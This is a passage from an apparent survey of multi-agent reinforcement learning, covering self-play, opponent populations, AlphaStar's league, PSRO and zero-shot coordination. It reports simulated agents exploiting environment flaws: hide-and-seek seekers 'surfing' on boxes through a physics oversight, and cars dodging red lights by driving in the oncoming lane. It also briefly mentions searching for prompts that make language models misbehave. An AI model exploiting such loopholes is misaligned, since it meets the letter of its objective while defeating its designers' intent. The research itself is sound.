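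The usual method trains a drone alone and rewards it at every step for getting closer to the next gate. Drones trained this way completed 98 to 100 percent of simulated runs on clear tracks but none on tracks with obstacles, because going around an obstacle means temporarily moving away from the gate. The drones trained in competition won an average of 91 percent of their simulated races against drones trained by three other methods.

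One of these methods trained a drone with the same sparse reward but no rival. The drone flew more slowly than the conventionally trained one on clear tracks and never completed a full run on the harder obstacle course. But without a rival, the reward gives a drone much less incentive to fly fast. The comparison shows that having a rival to beat helps, but it doesn't show whether training against a learner has any benefit beyond that incentive.

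The racing drones also learned tactics. In one real race, the leader swung wide as it entered a gate, which forced its rival into the frame. After a rival crashed, the remaining drone flew more cautiously, with a top speed of 8.7 metres a second instead of 9.9. But in three real races against an unfamiliar drone that flew badly, the competitively trained drone crashed every time, twice when it was well ahead.

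In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) raced up to four drones at once, at up to 22 metres a second. The drones learned to overtake, to block, and to yield when overtaking was unsafe. Training took about 27 hours on a single consumer graphics card. In four races, each with three drones against the five-time Swiss champion Marvin Schaepper, the drones completed 92 percent of the course on average and Schaepper completed 58 percent. However, the drones had better information, since a motion-capture system gave them everyone's position while Schaepper flew by onboard camera.

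Self-play was only part of the training behind this success. The best policy trained against its own past versions 75 percent of the time, and the rest of the time against a fixed pool of 20 policies trained in other ways. In simulated races against a mixed field, a policy trained only against its own past versions completed about 80 percent of the course, and the policy that also faced the fixed pool did better.

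### Counter-strategies and the use of objects

Hide-and-seek is the best-documented arms race in this literature. In the main version of the game that Baker and colleagues designed, one to three hiders and one to three seekers share a walled area with three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. Agents can move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. A game lasts 240 steps, and the seekers cannot move for the first 40 percent, which gives the hiders time to prepare. After that, each hider earns 1 point per step if all the hiders are out of sight and loses 1 point if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers' rewards are the reverse, and neither team earns points for touching a box or a ramp.

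| New behaviour | Games played by then |
|---|---|
| Seekers chase, and hiders run away | early in training |
| Hiders build forts from boxes and lock them | about 25 million |
| Seekers push ramps up to the forts and climb in | about 100 million |
| Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them | 110–130 million |
| Seekers "surf" to the forts on top of boxes | about 380 million |
| Hiders lock every box before building | later still |

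The researchers expected the fourth stage to be the last, since the hiders had apparently taken away the seekers' only tool. But agents in the simulator can propel themselves even when their feet are off the ground. The seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box, hold on to it and ride it to the fort. The last two stages therefore depended on an oversight in the simulated physics.

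The arms race needed a lot of computation. Reaching the fourth stage took 34 hours and 31.7 billion steps. By default, each update of the network used a batch of 64,000 short stretches of play. Half of that was enough, but runs with 16,000 or fewer never reached the fourth stage. Training also relied on a second network, which estimated future rewards and received the full state of the world, including what walls hid from the agents. When that network had only the agents' partial view, the agents got no further than using ramps with the same amount of computation.

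The strongest evidence that a few agents are enough comes from a version of the game with one hider and one seeker. When the walls varied at random from game to game, this pair went through all six stages, as the larger teams did. The number of players did matter in a simpler setting, an open area without walls, where games with one to three players a side produced four stages and games that always had one a side produced only two. The comparison stops at six players, so it doesn't show what much larger groups would do. Baker and colleagues also doubt that longer play would produce more than six stages, which suggests that the objects in the game also set a limit.

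Different rules led to different uses of the boxes. In one variant, the seekers tried to eat food and the hiders tried to protect it. The hiders learned to push the immobile seekers into a corner during the preparation phase and wall them in with boxes, rather than build a large fort around the food as the designers had expected. In another variant, hiders earned a bonus for eating food while hidden, and the food reappeared in a new place each time. The hiders learned to build a fort big enough to cover every place the food could appear, as long as that region was small. When the region's side grew from a fifth to a quarter of the playing area's side, they gave up on the food and built a small fort for themselves.

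Curiosity rewards are a common alternative to competition for making agents explore without telling them what to do. They reward an agent for reaching situations it has rarely been in. Baker and colleagues gave agents this kind of reward in the same physical world they used for hide-and-seek. When the reward tracked only where the boxes were, the agents moved them around a great deal. When it tracked everything the agents could observe, they moved the boxes much less, because a situation can be new in endless ways without anything important having changed. A person therefore had to tell the curious agents what was worth exploring, which wasn't necessary for the hide-and-seek agents.

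The comparison was closer when agents from both kinds of training had to learn new tasks. On three of five tests, the hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both the curious agents and agents that started from scratch. These tests included locking a box and returning to the starting point, and placing boxes on marked sites. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly worse than the curious ones at counting objects that had moved out of sight. They also learned to build a shelter around a cylinder more slowly than agents that started from scratch, even though they had built shelters in millions of games. On the tests that involved handling boxes, agents from the first stage of training, before any had used a tool, did about as well as agents from the last. The hide-and-seek agents seem to have learned to build shelters as a skill for winning the game, rather than a general ability to build.

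### Division of labour within a team

Hide-and-seek also gives some of the clearest figures on teamwork among copies. Once seekers had learned to surf, hiders tried to lock every box during the preparation phase. Teams of two locked 25 percent more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36 percent more. These increases were much smaller than the increases in team size, though some games had only a few boxes to lock. In a simpler version with one fixed room, one hider pulled the ramp inside while the other fetched a box and passed it to its teammate.

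Simulated football requires teammates to coordinate from moment to moment. In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019) built a two-a-side game with realistic physics. Each player had a round body with two fixed arms and kicked the ball by spinning. Players chose an action every 0.05 seconds in matches of up to 45 seconds, so each made up to 900 decisions per match. At first the players moved at random, then they all chased the ball, and eventually they began to cooperate. According to Baker and colleagues, they learned to pass and intercept.

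Liu's team trained a population of 32 football policies rather than using pure self-play, and drew four at random for each match. The policies started with simple individual rewards, and a selection process adjusted how much each reward counted. A policy whose expected win rate against another fell below 47 percent could be replaced by a slightly altered copy of the stronger one. Over time, the rewards shifted towards winning the match. The experiment therefore shows what four players can learn in one episode, but not what a single policy would have learned from playing with copies of itself. In hide-and-seek, teamwork appeared without a population of policies or evolving rewards.

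OpenAI Five is the largest test of teamwork among copies of one network. In Dota 2, each team tries to destroy the other's base, and each copy made about 20,000 decisions in a 45-minute game. The network had 159 million parameters and an input indicating which hero each copy controlled. It trained for 180 days over a ten-month period, using the mixture of current and past opponents described earlier. In April 2019 the system beat OG, the reigning world champions, two games to none.

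OpenAI then let the public play against OpenAI Five for four days. It won 7,215 of 7,257 games (99.4 percent), including 3,140 that the human players abandoned. Without those, it won 99.0 percent. Twenty-nine different teams beat it, so more than one group of players found weaknesses.

As in wrestling, competition was not the only factor that contributed to the result. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that extra rewards for events such as collecting resources were important for successful training. Scripts decided the order in which heroes bought items and learned abilities, and the system could play only 17 of the game's 117 heroes. Part of the division of labour also came from the game's designers, who had given each hero different abilities.

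### Sharing a road

Driving is the largest recent test of self-play. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) notes that most successes of self-play came in variants of zero-sum games, while road users' interests partly coincide. The arms-race argument is weaker for driving because, unlike a better chess opponent, a better driver in the next lane may make an agent's task easier.

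Self-play has nonetheless produced capable simulated drivers. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a single network with six million parameters to control every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian in a simulator called Gigaflow. The simulator ran 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. The network drove 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days on a machine with eight graphics processors, and it never trained on recordings of human drivers.

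Agents earned rewards for reaching their goals and keeping to their lanes, and lost reward for collisions, red-light violations and harsh braking. The weights on these terms varied randomly between agents, so some drove cautiously and a few would drive against the traffic. Each agent received its own weights as input but not those of other agents, so it had to cope with neighbours whose driving style it could not predict. *SHRED* (2026) points out that this variety is limited because pedestrians and cyclists in Gigaflow move according to the same dynamics as cars. *SHRED* gives each type of road user its own dynamics, rewards and way of generating goals.

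Skills appeared gradually during training. In one test, an obstruction forced several lanes of cars to merge into one. After 100 million steps of experience, counted across all agents, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After a billion steps they avoided collisions but could not merge across several lanes, and after 100 billion every car merged reliably. Merging three streams of traffic without lights took a trillion steps. The final policy beat the previous best results on three driving benchmarks, whose scripted cars behaved differently from those it had trained with. On one benchmark it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and the researchers judged that it could have avoided only five.

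In long simulations with copies of itself, all set to prioritise safety, the policy averaged three million kilometres between incidents. American drivers have about one police-reported crash every 829,000 kilometres. The figures are not comparable, because human drivers share real roads with strangers.

A later attempt to build a similar system shows how much this can matter. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained smaller networks on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with 32 agents in each area. Their cars turned from the correct lane in 127 of 128 tests. But on a benchmark where Gigaflow's policy scored 93 out of 100, theirs scored 29 and 30. One problem was that the cars relied on others to cooperate. When a car pulled out to pass another and met an oncoming car, both braked and stayed there.

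Some cars also evaded red lights by driving in the oncoming lane, because the simulator marked a red light as a line across only the lane entering the junction. The networks were a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and had much less training, so a larger system might do better, but more training would not close this loophole.

Other results from 2026 are mixed. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) extends the method to policies that drive from images and reports that performance kept improving with more experience. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) reports that after 100 billion agent steps, self-play policies still had a gap between their collision rates among copies of themselves and among scripted cars. It credits Gigaflow's randomised rewards, not just its scale, with closing that gap.

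Gigaflow has many agents but few distinct policies. The table shows both numbers for the main experiments in this section, not counting stored past copies of policies.

| Experiment | Players in one episode | Separately trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| Wrestling and kicking | 2 | 1 or 2 |
| Two-drone racing | 2 | 2 |
| Four-drone racing | 4 | 1 learner and a fixed pool of 20 |
| Hide-and-seek | 2–6 | 1 |
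| Simulated football | 4 | 32 |
| OpenAI Five | 10 | 1 |
| Gigaflow | 1–150 | 1 |

Driving therefore supports the claim that one policy can learn a great deal from copies of itself. It is weak evidence that a few players per world are enough, because some driving situations, such as traffic jams, need many cars.

### What has rarely emerged

The papers report no agents that learned to trade, built an institution that outlasted its members, or kept to one occupation while others took up different ones. Much of this follows from the design of the games. In a two-player zero-sum game, no exchange can benefit both players, so one would always refuse. Teammates who share a reward can hand each other a box, but neither gains anything by asking for something in return.

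Institutions face a different obstacle, because nothing the agents build outlasts a single game. A game of hide-and-seek ends after 240 steps and a football match after 45 seconds, and only the weights of the agents' networks carry over to the next. Stable specialisation is unlikely when every agent runs the same network. In the football experiment the policies did differ, but the four players in each match were picked at random, so no policy had regular partners to specialise with.

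In a partial exception, Geles and colleagues trained one group of four drones with separate networks that always raced together. These drones settled on complementary lines around the course and almost never collided. When each policy instead raced against copies of itself, it completed only about 60 percent of the course. Each drone had specialised in a way that worked only with its original partners.

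Sisask's cars developed something like a convention for which car goes first, though it differed from the traffic code. In 63 tests, two cars approached a junction or roundabout on a collision course, one on the main road and the other behind a line requiring it to give way. They never collided, but in 59 percent of the tests the car on the main road gave way. Hiding the lines from the cars changed the result in only one test. Such a convention is easy to establish when one policy drives both cars, whereas a human institution has to work among people with different habits and interests.

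Agents trained outside pure self-play have come closer to developing social rules and trade. Pasumarti and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Vinitsky and others in which agents learned social norms from public sanctions. In *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Johanson and colleagues trained agents that learned to produce and exchange fruit at prices that reflected local scarcity. In *The AI Economist* (2020), Zheng and colleagues trained simulated workers that specialised, some gathering materials to sell and others building houses. In both trade studies, however, the designers built in the means of exchange, so the agents had to learn what to trade and when, but not to invent trade itself. The workers in *The AI Economist* also differed in skill from the start.

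## The case for training against many different opponents

A policy that beats its predecessor may be no better than earlier versions. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) points out that self-play assumes transitivity, meaning that if each new version beats the last, it should also beat all the earlier ones. Where that assumption fails, a learner can win every match against its previous version and still end up where it started. The proposed remedy is to train against a varied set of policies. This increases the number of policies in the population but not the number of players in each game, which is only two in most of the experiments below.

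In a transitive game, each policy *v* has a strength *f*(*v*), and its payoff against policy *w* is *f*(*v*) − *f*(*w*), so improving against one opponent means improving against all of them. In a purely cyclic game, an agent's payoffs against all possible opponents average zero, so every gain against one opponent brings a loss against another. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric two-player zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. The case for training against a population of opponents depends on how large the cyclic part is and whether a learner gets stuck cycling through strategies.

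### How a learner can miss the best strategy

A version of rock, paper, scissors could include a fourth strategy, X, that beats the other three and is therefore the best in the game. A learner might face only its latest copy and, of the strategies that beat that copy, adopt the one that beats the fewest others.

1. Against rock, both paper and X win. Paper is the weaker of the two, so the learner switches to paper.
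2. Against paper, both scissors and X win, and the learner switches to scissors.
3. Against scissors, both rock and X win, and the learner goes back to rock.

The learner wins at every step and never finds X. Its rule resembles learning by small adjustments, which often stops at the first change that works. Against rock, a learner that looked for the highest score would also have no reason to choose X over paper, since both win every time.

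If the learner must instead beat a population of rock, paper and scissors on average, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, it has to choose X. Rock, paper and scissors each tie with themselves, beat one opponent and lose to the other, for a total of zero. X beats all three, for a total of three.

A population of two may be too small to stop the cycling. Against rock and paper, paper scores 1, because it beats rock and ties with itself. The learner can therefore replace rock with a second paper, then move on to scissors and continue round the cycle as before. A stricter rule, requiring a new strategy to beat every member of the population, would force X here too.

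Some games have no X to find. In the disc game, each agent is a point in a disc, and the payoff to agent *v* at (*v*₁, *v*₂) against agent *w* at (*w*₁, *w*₂) is

φ(*v*, *w*) = *v*₁*w*₂ − *v*₂*w*₁

The agent at (1, 0) beats the one at (0, 1) by one point. The agent at (0, 1) beats the one at (−1, 0), which beats the one at (0, −1), which beats the one at (1, 0). The agent at the centre ties with all the others, and every other agent beats half of the disc and loses to the other half.

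Adding opponents doesn't help in this game because the payoff is linear in the opponent's position. An agent's average payoff against a population of any size therefore equals its payoff against a single agent at the population's average position. For example, facing (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally often gives the same average payoff as facing (0.5, 0.5). If the average position is the centre, no agent can beat the population on average. A varied population can lead a learner out of a cycle only if the game also has a direction in which strategies get better.

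### The spinning top

Games that people enjoy do seem to have such a direction. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose that these games are shaped like a spinning top. Height represents transitive strength, and width represents how many strategies of similar strength beat one another in cycles. The shape is narrow at both ends and wide in the middle because few strategies are very strong or very weak and many are mediocre. They suggest that games have this shape because people keep playing a game if practice lets them beat beginners and if it offers several styles that counter one another.

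Part of this account is a theorem about how long cycles can get. Czarnecki and colleagues call a game *n*-bit communicative if each player can send the other *n* bits of information through its moves before a win or a loss becomes impossible. They prove that in such a game one can write down any table of wins, draws and losses among 2^*n* strategies (rounded down to a whole number), and there will be strategies whose results match it. The proof shows how to build them:

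1. Give each strategy a number.
2. Have each strategy spell out its number in its opening moves, using an agreed code.
3. Once both players have read each other's numbers, have them look up the result in the table and play to produce it. The one that is supposed to lose does so on purpose.

If the table describes a cycle, the strategies form a cycle. Tic-tac-toe is 5.58-bit communicative, which allows any table of 47 strategies. In Go, each player can place stones on its own half of the board, and the order in which it fills 180 points can carry at least 1,000 bits. Go therefore contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. Ten minutes of StarCraft or Dota allows at least 36,000 bits. These figures are lower bounds and can be far too low. A single round of rock-paper-scissors scores zero bits because it leaves no time for messages, even though the whole game is a cycle.

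The theorem proves that enormous cycles exist, but a learner might never encounter them. The strategies in the proof lose games on purpose, which an agent rewarded for winning has no reason to do. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that people are unlikely to play this way and that the theorem does not establish the spinning-top shape. They recalculated the bound in tic-tac-toe for players that look a fixed number of moves ahead. The guaranteed cycles became shorter as the players looked further ahead, which gives some support for the narrow upper part of the spinning top.

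### When a population guarantees progress

To measure the shape of a game, Czarnecki and colleagues sort a sample of strategies into levels, a procedure they call Nash clustering.

1. Treat each strategy in the sample as a single move, and find a Nash equilibrium of the resulting game.
2. Put every strategy that the equilibrium plays with positive probability into the top cluster.
3. Remove those strategies and repeat with the rest until none are left.

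In the example above, X forms the top cluster by itself, and rock, paper and scissors form the next. The size of a cluster indicates how much cycling there is at that level. A member of a higher cluster may lose to a member of a lower one, but the higher cluster's best mixture at least ties the lower cluster's best mixture.

If a population contains an entire cluster, any new policy that beats every member is therefore guaranteed to come from a higher cluster. A policy from the same cluster would already be in the population, and it cannot beat itself. A policy from a lower cluster could not beat every member of a higher one, because it would then also beat the higher cluster's best mixture.

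The guarantee covers only one step, since the next population may not contain a whole cluster. Czarnecki and colleagues prove a longer-lasting guarantee for games with perfect layers, in which every strategy beats every strategy in the layers below. In these games, a population of fixed size will reach the top if it is at least as large as the widest layer and each new member beats all the current ones, because only a limited number of newcomers can come from one layer before the next has to come from a higher one. In practice, nobody can know the widest layer's size without searching the whole game tree, which would be enough to solve the game directly. The result helps to explain why populations work, but researchers can't use it to decide how many policies to train.

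### How large a population real games need

Czarnecki's team tested the idea on nine games: small versions of Go, Hex and Quoridor, two forms of tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, and StarCraft II. Tic-tac-toe alone has about 10^567 strategies that behave differently, so the researchers had to sample them. For the board games, they used search programs that looked ahead by different amounts, with many random seeds, including some designed to lose. Removing duplicates left about 1,000 agents per game, and every pair played twice. The StarCraft agents came from the AlphaStar project described below.

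All nine games showed the spinning-top shape. The team then simulated learning with populations of different sizes. Each simulation started with the weakest agents in the sample and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with the weakest agent that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled. Somewhat larger ones improved before they too got stuck in a cycle. Above a critical size, the population reached the strongest agent in almost all the experiments.

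The artificial games behaved differently. In the disc game, with 1,000 random points as agents, populations of every size kept cycling, while in a purely transitive game a population of one was enough. In Colonel Blotto, players secretly divide a fixed number of units among several fields, and the clusters keep growing as strategies get stronger. Any good division of units works equally well with the fields swapped around, so a strong player has to mix more and more divisions.

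These simulations use no neural networks. The "learner" picks from a fixed list of about 1,000 agents, while a real learner has to discover each new strategy. The critical sizes also depend on which agents are sampled. The StarCraft sample is particularly skewed because the agents' designers trained later agents to beat earlier ones, which could produce part of the shape.

Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, looked for the same pattern in human play. They used databases with over a billion games to build a table of results between players of different ratings. Cycling was most common between Lichess ratings of 1300 and 1700, and the same kind of simulated learning reached the top with populations of 50 or more. But each "strategy" in this table is a rating band that averages over players of every style. The figure of 50 therefore counts rating bands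 and probably depends on how finely the researchers divided them, so it is weak evidence about how many chess-playing networks a laboratory should train.

AlphaZero surpassed the best human chess players by training one network against copies of itself. Czarnecki and colleagues explain such results by arguing that a learner that starts out strong needs less diversity. Imitating people or using a well-suited network can start a learner above the skill levels with the most competing styles, so it has fewer styles to cover. Training against a population would then matter most for learners that start weak in games with many competing styles. This explanation does not settle whether cycles disappear among very strong players.

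### Fictitious play

Fictitious play, which George Brown described in 1951, is the oldest way to use a varied set of opponents. At each step, the learner adds a best response to an even mixture of all its past policies.

In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that starts with rock moves to paper. Paper is also the best response to an even mixture of rock and paper, because it beats rock and ties with itself, while scissors beats paper but loses to rock. The learner therefore stays with paper longer than it would in plain self-play. It keeps switching moves after that, but less and less often, and the shares of the three moves approach one third each. If X is available, a learner that finds exact best responses chooses it no later than its third policy, because X beats both rock and paper.

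In two-player zero-sum games, the mixture of all past policies converges to a Nash equilibrium. The latest policy may not converge, so a player has to sample at random from all past policies to get this guarantee.

Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues (2020), in *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework*, tested neural networks on a ten-round version of rock-paper-scissors in which players remembered the last three rounds. They saved 100 copies of each learner during training and played them against one another. Learners trained only against their latest copy went in cycles. Those trained against the newer half of their history beat most copies from that half but lost to some just too old to be included. Learners trained against their whole history came close to the ideal, with each copy beating most of its predecessors.

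When opponents are sampled evenly from the whole history, the earliest copies come up most often over a training run and may be too weak to teach much. Hernandez's team tried a correction that favoured newer copies, and the cycles came back. Each set of results comes from a single training run, though the researchers describe it as typical. The team also used the kind of game in which old opponents should matter most. The humanoid wrestlers described earlier, by contrast, did better when they trained against only the newer half of their history.

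### Policy-space response oracles

Uniform sampling picks old policies regardless of whether they are still worth beating. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi et al., 2017) introduced a more selective method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO). An "oracle" is any procedure that finds a good reply to given opponents.

1. Start with one random policy for each player.
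2. Play the stored policies against one another and record the average results in a table.
3. Use the table to decide how often each stored policy should appear as an opponent.
4. Train a new policy against opponents drawn with those probabilities, while the opponents stay fixed.
5. Add the new policy to the collection and return to step 2.

The opponents don't change during step 4, so the learner faces a stationary problem and any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm will work. Several older methods differ only in step 3. Always choosing the newest stored policy as the opponent produces a series of best responses, each to the previous version. Choosing every stored policy with equal probability gives fictitious play. With two players, taking the probabilities from a Nash equilibrium of the table gives the double oracle algorithm.

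An equilibrium may give some stored policies no weight, so the learner gets no practice against them. In games with more than two players or mixed motives, the learner may also overfit to one particular equilibrium. Lanctot and colleagues therefore gave every stored policy at least a small chance of appearing as an opponent.

They also devised a test of whether agents had learned to play the game or only to play with one another. The test, called joint-policy correlation, is a form of cross-play between training runs that differ only in their random seeds. If *D* is the average score of players from the same run and *O* is the average for players from different runs, the proportional loss is

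(*D* − *O*) / *D*

If partners from the same run average 30 points and partners from different runs average 20, for example, the loss is one third. Lanctot's team applied the test to agents that had learned independently in small grid worlds. One was laser tag, in which a player scores by hitting another twice with a beam. The problem was worse when players could see less of the world, possibly because an agent with a poor view has to rely more on the habits it has come to expect of the other player.

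Lanctot and colleagues had to reduce the method's computing requirements to run it at scale. The table of results grows exponentially with the number of players, and each new policy may have to relearn the basics of the game. Their practical version trains a fixed number of policies in parallel, each responding to policies at the levels below it, and does not need the full table. The drawback is that each policy trains against slightly outdated copies of the others.

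In a later variant, Balduzzi and colleagues train each useful policy only against the opponents it already beats or ties with. This rewards each policy for its strengths and keeps the specialists distinct. Training a policy against opponents that beat it can destroy variety, even though it seems more sensible. If rock trains against paper, for example, it becomes more like scissors, and the population soon loses its rock.

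Balduzzi's team tried this on Colonel Blotto, with ten coins and three areas, and on a related game with continuous choices. Their variant produced the strongest populations in both. Training against an equilibrium mixture of opponents worked about as well as training against an even mixture, and self-play did worst. But self-play produces a single final agent, while the other methods produce a population. When the researchers kept all of self-play's past agents, it slightly outperformed the equilibrium and even-mixture methods in Blotto, though it still came last in the other game. At least in Blotto, much of the benefit seems to come from keeping old policies, and less from choosing training opponents well.

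### AlphaStar's league

The largest test of opponent diversity is AlphaStar, a program for the strategy game StarCraft II. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe a game with about 10^26 possible choices at each step and many strategies that counter one another. Random exploration rarely leads an agent from one strategy to another. For example, an agent that has learned to fight with ground units will lose more often when it first tries aircraft, and it would need thousands of well-chosen steps before aircraft helped it win.

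AlphaStar's designers organised its training as a league.

1. They first trained networks to imitate recorded human games. These networks were the starting point for every learner.
2. Three *main agents*, one for each of the game's playable races, trained against one another and against past players. They met the opponents that beat them most often more frequently.
3. Three *main exploiters* trained only against the current main agents, to find their weaknesses.
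4. Six *league exploiters* trained against all past players, to find weaknesses that the whole league shared.
5. All twelve learners regularly added frozen copies of themselves to the league. The designers periodically reset the exploiters to an imitation network so that they would look for something new.

An exploiter that wins with one risky opening is useful if it forces the main agents to learn a defence, even if it is not a good all-round player. The league grew to almost 900 players over 44 days. Each learner used 32 of Google's specialised AI chips, for a total of 384.

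AlphaStar's finished agents ranked above 99.8 percent of active human players on the game's official server. The main agents also seem to have become harder to exploit during training. The main exploiters did worse as training went on, the main agents did better against test opponents that followed human strategies, and an equilibrium among all the agents gave little weight to older ones. But the ranking is weak evidence of how AlphaStar would hold up against a determined opponent, because the human players didn't know whom they were facing and couldn't practise against the same agent repeatedly.

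Vinyals and colleagues also compared ways of choosing opponents in a smaller setup with one map, one race and only main agents. They measured playing strength by Elo rating and forgetting by the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Opponents in training | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Latest copy only | 1519 | 46% |
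| Past versions, sampled evenly | 1143 | about 70% |
| Past versions, favouring those that beat the agent | 1273 | about 70% |
| Half latest copy, half difficult past versions | 1540 | about 70% |

Pure self-play produced a strong agent that forgot how to beat some of its old versions. Training only against old versions prevented this forgetting but made the agent much weaker. Combining the two methods kept the benefits of both, though the resulting agent was rated only 21 points higher than the one trained by pure self-play.

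The exploiters made a bigger difference. The main agents' rating rose from 1540 to 1693 with main exploiters, and to 1824 when league exploiters were added too. On the usual Elo scale, a gap of 284 points means winning about 84 percent of games. A measure of how well the whole league resisted exploitation rose from 6 to 35 to 62 percent over the same steps. Adding exploiters also means training more networks, so some of this gain may come from the extra computation. The results are still good evidence that an agent can learn things from opponents with a different goal that it cannot learn from its own past versions.

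But human games mattered more than the exploiters in these tests. Without any human data, the agents reached a rating of 149, below the 418 of the game's built-in Very Easy bot. Imitation alone gave a rating of 936. Rewarding agents for following strategies sampled from human games added 140 points beyond the other uses of human data. The league's initial agents were all trained by imitation (DeepMind, 2019). The league could refine and defend against a wide range of strategies, but people had supplied much of that range. AlphaStar therefore supports training against varied opponents, but it is much weaker evidence that a league can produce that variety by itself.

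### Capture the Flag

The Capture the Flag project had no human games to imitate. Jaderberg and colleagues used a modified version of the shooting game Quake III Arena, in which two teams try to carry each other's flag home. Agents saw only the pixels on the screen and the points they scored. The project's 30 policies trained in three repeated steps:

1. The system chose players of similar skill for a five-minute match on a newly generated map.
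2. Each policy learned from its own experience, using its own set of rewards for events such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent.
3. As in the simulated football described earlier, the system sometimes replaced a weak policy with a copy of a stronger one, with slightly altered rewards and learning settings.

The third step addresses infrequent rewards, a separate problem from cycling. A single win or loss after five minutes gives an agent little information about which of its thousands of actions were good, so it needs rewards more often. Training across the population identified which of these more frequent rewards led to winning. Early in training, agents gave themselves a large reward for picking up the opponents' flag. Later that reward shrank, and the penalty for letting opponents capture a flag doubled.

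On maps new to both sides, a pair of agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a pair of human players. The agents responded to a new opponent in 258 milliseconds, compared with 559 for people, and hit their targets more often. When the researchers reduced the agents' accuracy to a human level, the agents still won more often than people did.

Self-play agents did much worse than population-trained ones. They levelled off below strong human players when given hand-tuned rewards, and learned nothing when rewarded only for winning. But the population-trained agents also had evolving rewards and a network designed to work on two timescales, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from varied opponents.

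Evolving the population may even reduce its variety, because each replacement removes one policy and adds a near-copy of another. After many replacements, 30 policies may represent far fewer than 30 styles of play. Jaderberg and colleagues list the difficulty of maintaining diversity as one of the system's limitations. AlphaStar's designers dealt with this by giving some learners, called exploiters, a different goal and resetting them, so that training did not push them to become like the main agents.

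### Later methods and their costs

More recent work has tried to get the benefits of a population more efficiently. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (2024), a survey of the method's later variants, covers versions that train several policies in parallel, reward behavioural variety, or use one network to represent the whole population. It also cites applications outside board games, including simulated air combat and searching for prompts that make language models misbehave.

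In *JiangJun*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2023) combined PSRO with AlphaZero's search method to play xiangqi, or Chinese chess. They first looked for cycles in ordinary AlphaZero training and reported one among three successive versions, with win rates of 62, 54 and 63 percent. They played at least 100 games per pairing, which is few enough that the 54 percent result could easily be chance, so the cycle is suggestive at best.

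The evidence about exploitability is clearer. An opponent trained to beat the resulting program, also called JiangJun, won 8.41 percent of its games, while one trained to beat the standard AlphaZero version won 25.53 percent. A stronger attacker might do better against both. Most of the computation still went into playing games. Training used up to 90 data-centre graphics processors, of which 78 generated games, eight managed the population and four updated the network.

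Evaluation can take more computation than training in small games. Comparing every pair in a population of 100 policies takes 4,950 match-ups. Hernandez and colleagues used 30 games per match-up, which would bring the total to 148,500 games, whereas training each learner took 12,800. Balduzzi and colleagues left these comparisons out of their computing budget because their populations were small. In a league of 900 players, a full comparison would involve over 400,000 pairs.

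Training a new best response from scratch each time also takes a lot of experience. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) aims to reduce this by computing the responses from jointly collected experience.

Even a small population of fixed opponents can be useful, as it was for the racing drones described earlier. But every game against a stored policy takes up training time that the learner could have spent against a better opponent. That may be why old copies were a poor use of a small training budget in the card game Big 2.

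## The case for training with many different partners

In a cooperative game, two copies of one policy can settle on any convention, because both follow it automatically. The convention can earn them a perfect score, whereas a chess program would gain nothing from sharing one with its opponent. But it may fail completely with a partner from another training run, or with a person. Cooperating with a partner without any practice together is called zero-shot coordination.

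One proposed remedy is to train each policy with many partners that have different habits, much as AlphaStar's league trained agents against many different opponents. Again, most of the experiments have only two players in each game.

### A game with ten levers

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two strangers each pick one of ten levers without communicating. They earn 1 point if they pick the same lever and nothing otherwise. A policy trained by self-play learns to pick a particular lever, so it scores 1.0 when paired with a copy of itself. But which lever it learns is random, so policies from two separate runs match a tenth of the time and score 0.1 on average.

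Now suppose that one of the ten levers pays only 0.9.

| Policy | Score with its copy | Score with a policy from another run of the same method |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play, which picks a lever worth 1 | 1.0 | 0.11 |
| Always picks the lever worth 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

In the lever game, two players score only if they pick the same lever. Nine levers are worth 1 point each and a tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine, so agents from two separate runs match only one time in nine. Agents that haven't trained together could coordinate on the 0.9 lever, since it is the only one they can tell apart from the rest, but training that maximises an agent's score with a copy of itself will never choose it. On the joint-policy correlation test, which measures how much of their score agents lose when paired with partners from other runs, self-play agents lose 89 percent.

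Training with a pool of self-play partners would not teach an agent to pick the 0.9 lever either. If the pool has nine policies, each picking a different lever worth 1, an agent that picks the 0.9 lever scores nothing, while one that picks any other lever scores 1/9 on average.

A pool of partners does help if the game repeats and the learner can see what its partner picked. The learner can guess in the first round and copy its partner from then on. Over ten rounds this earns 1/9 + 9, or about 9.1 points on average, slightly more than the 9 points that two players would earn by always choosing the 0.9 lever. But copying works only if the partner stays with its choice. If two copiers start on different levers, they swap levers every round and never match.

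### Overcooked with people

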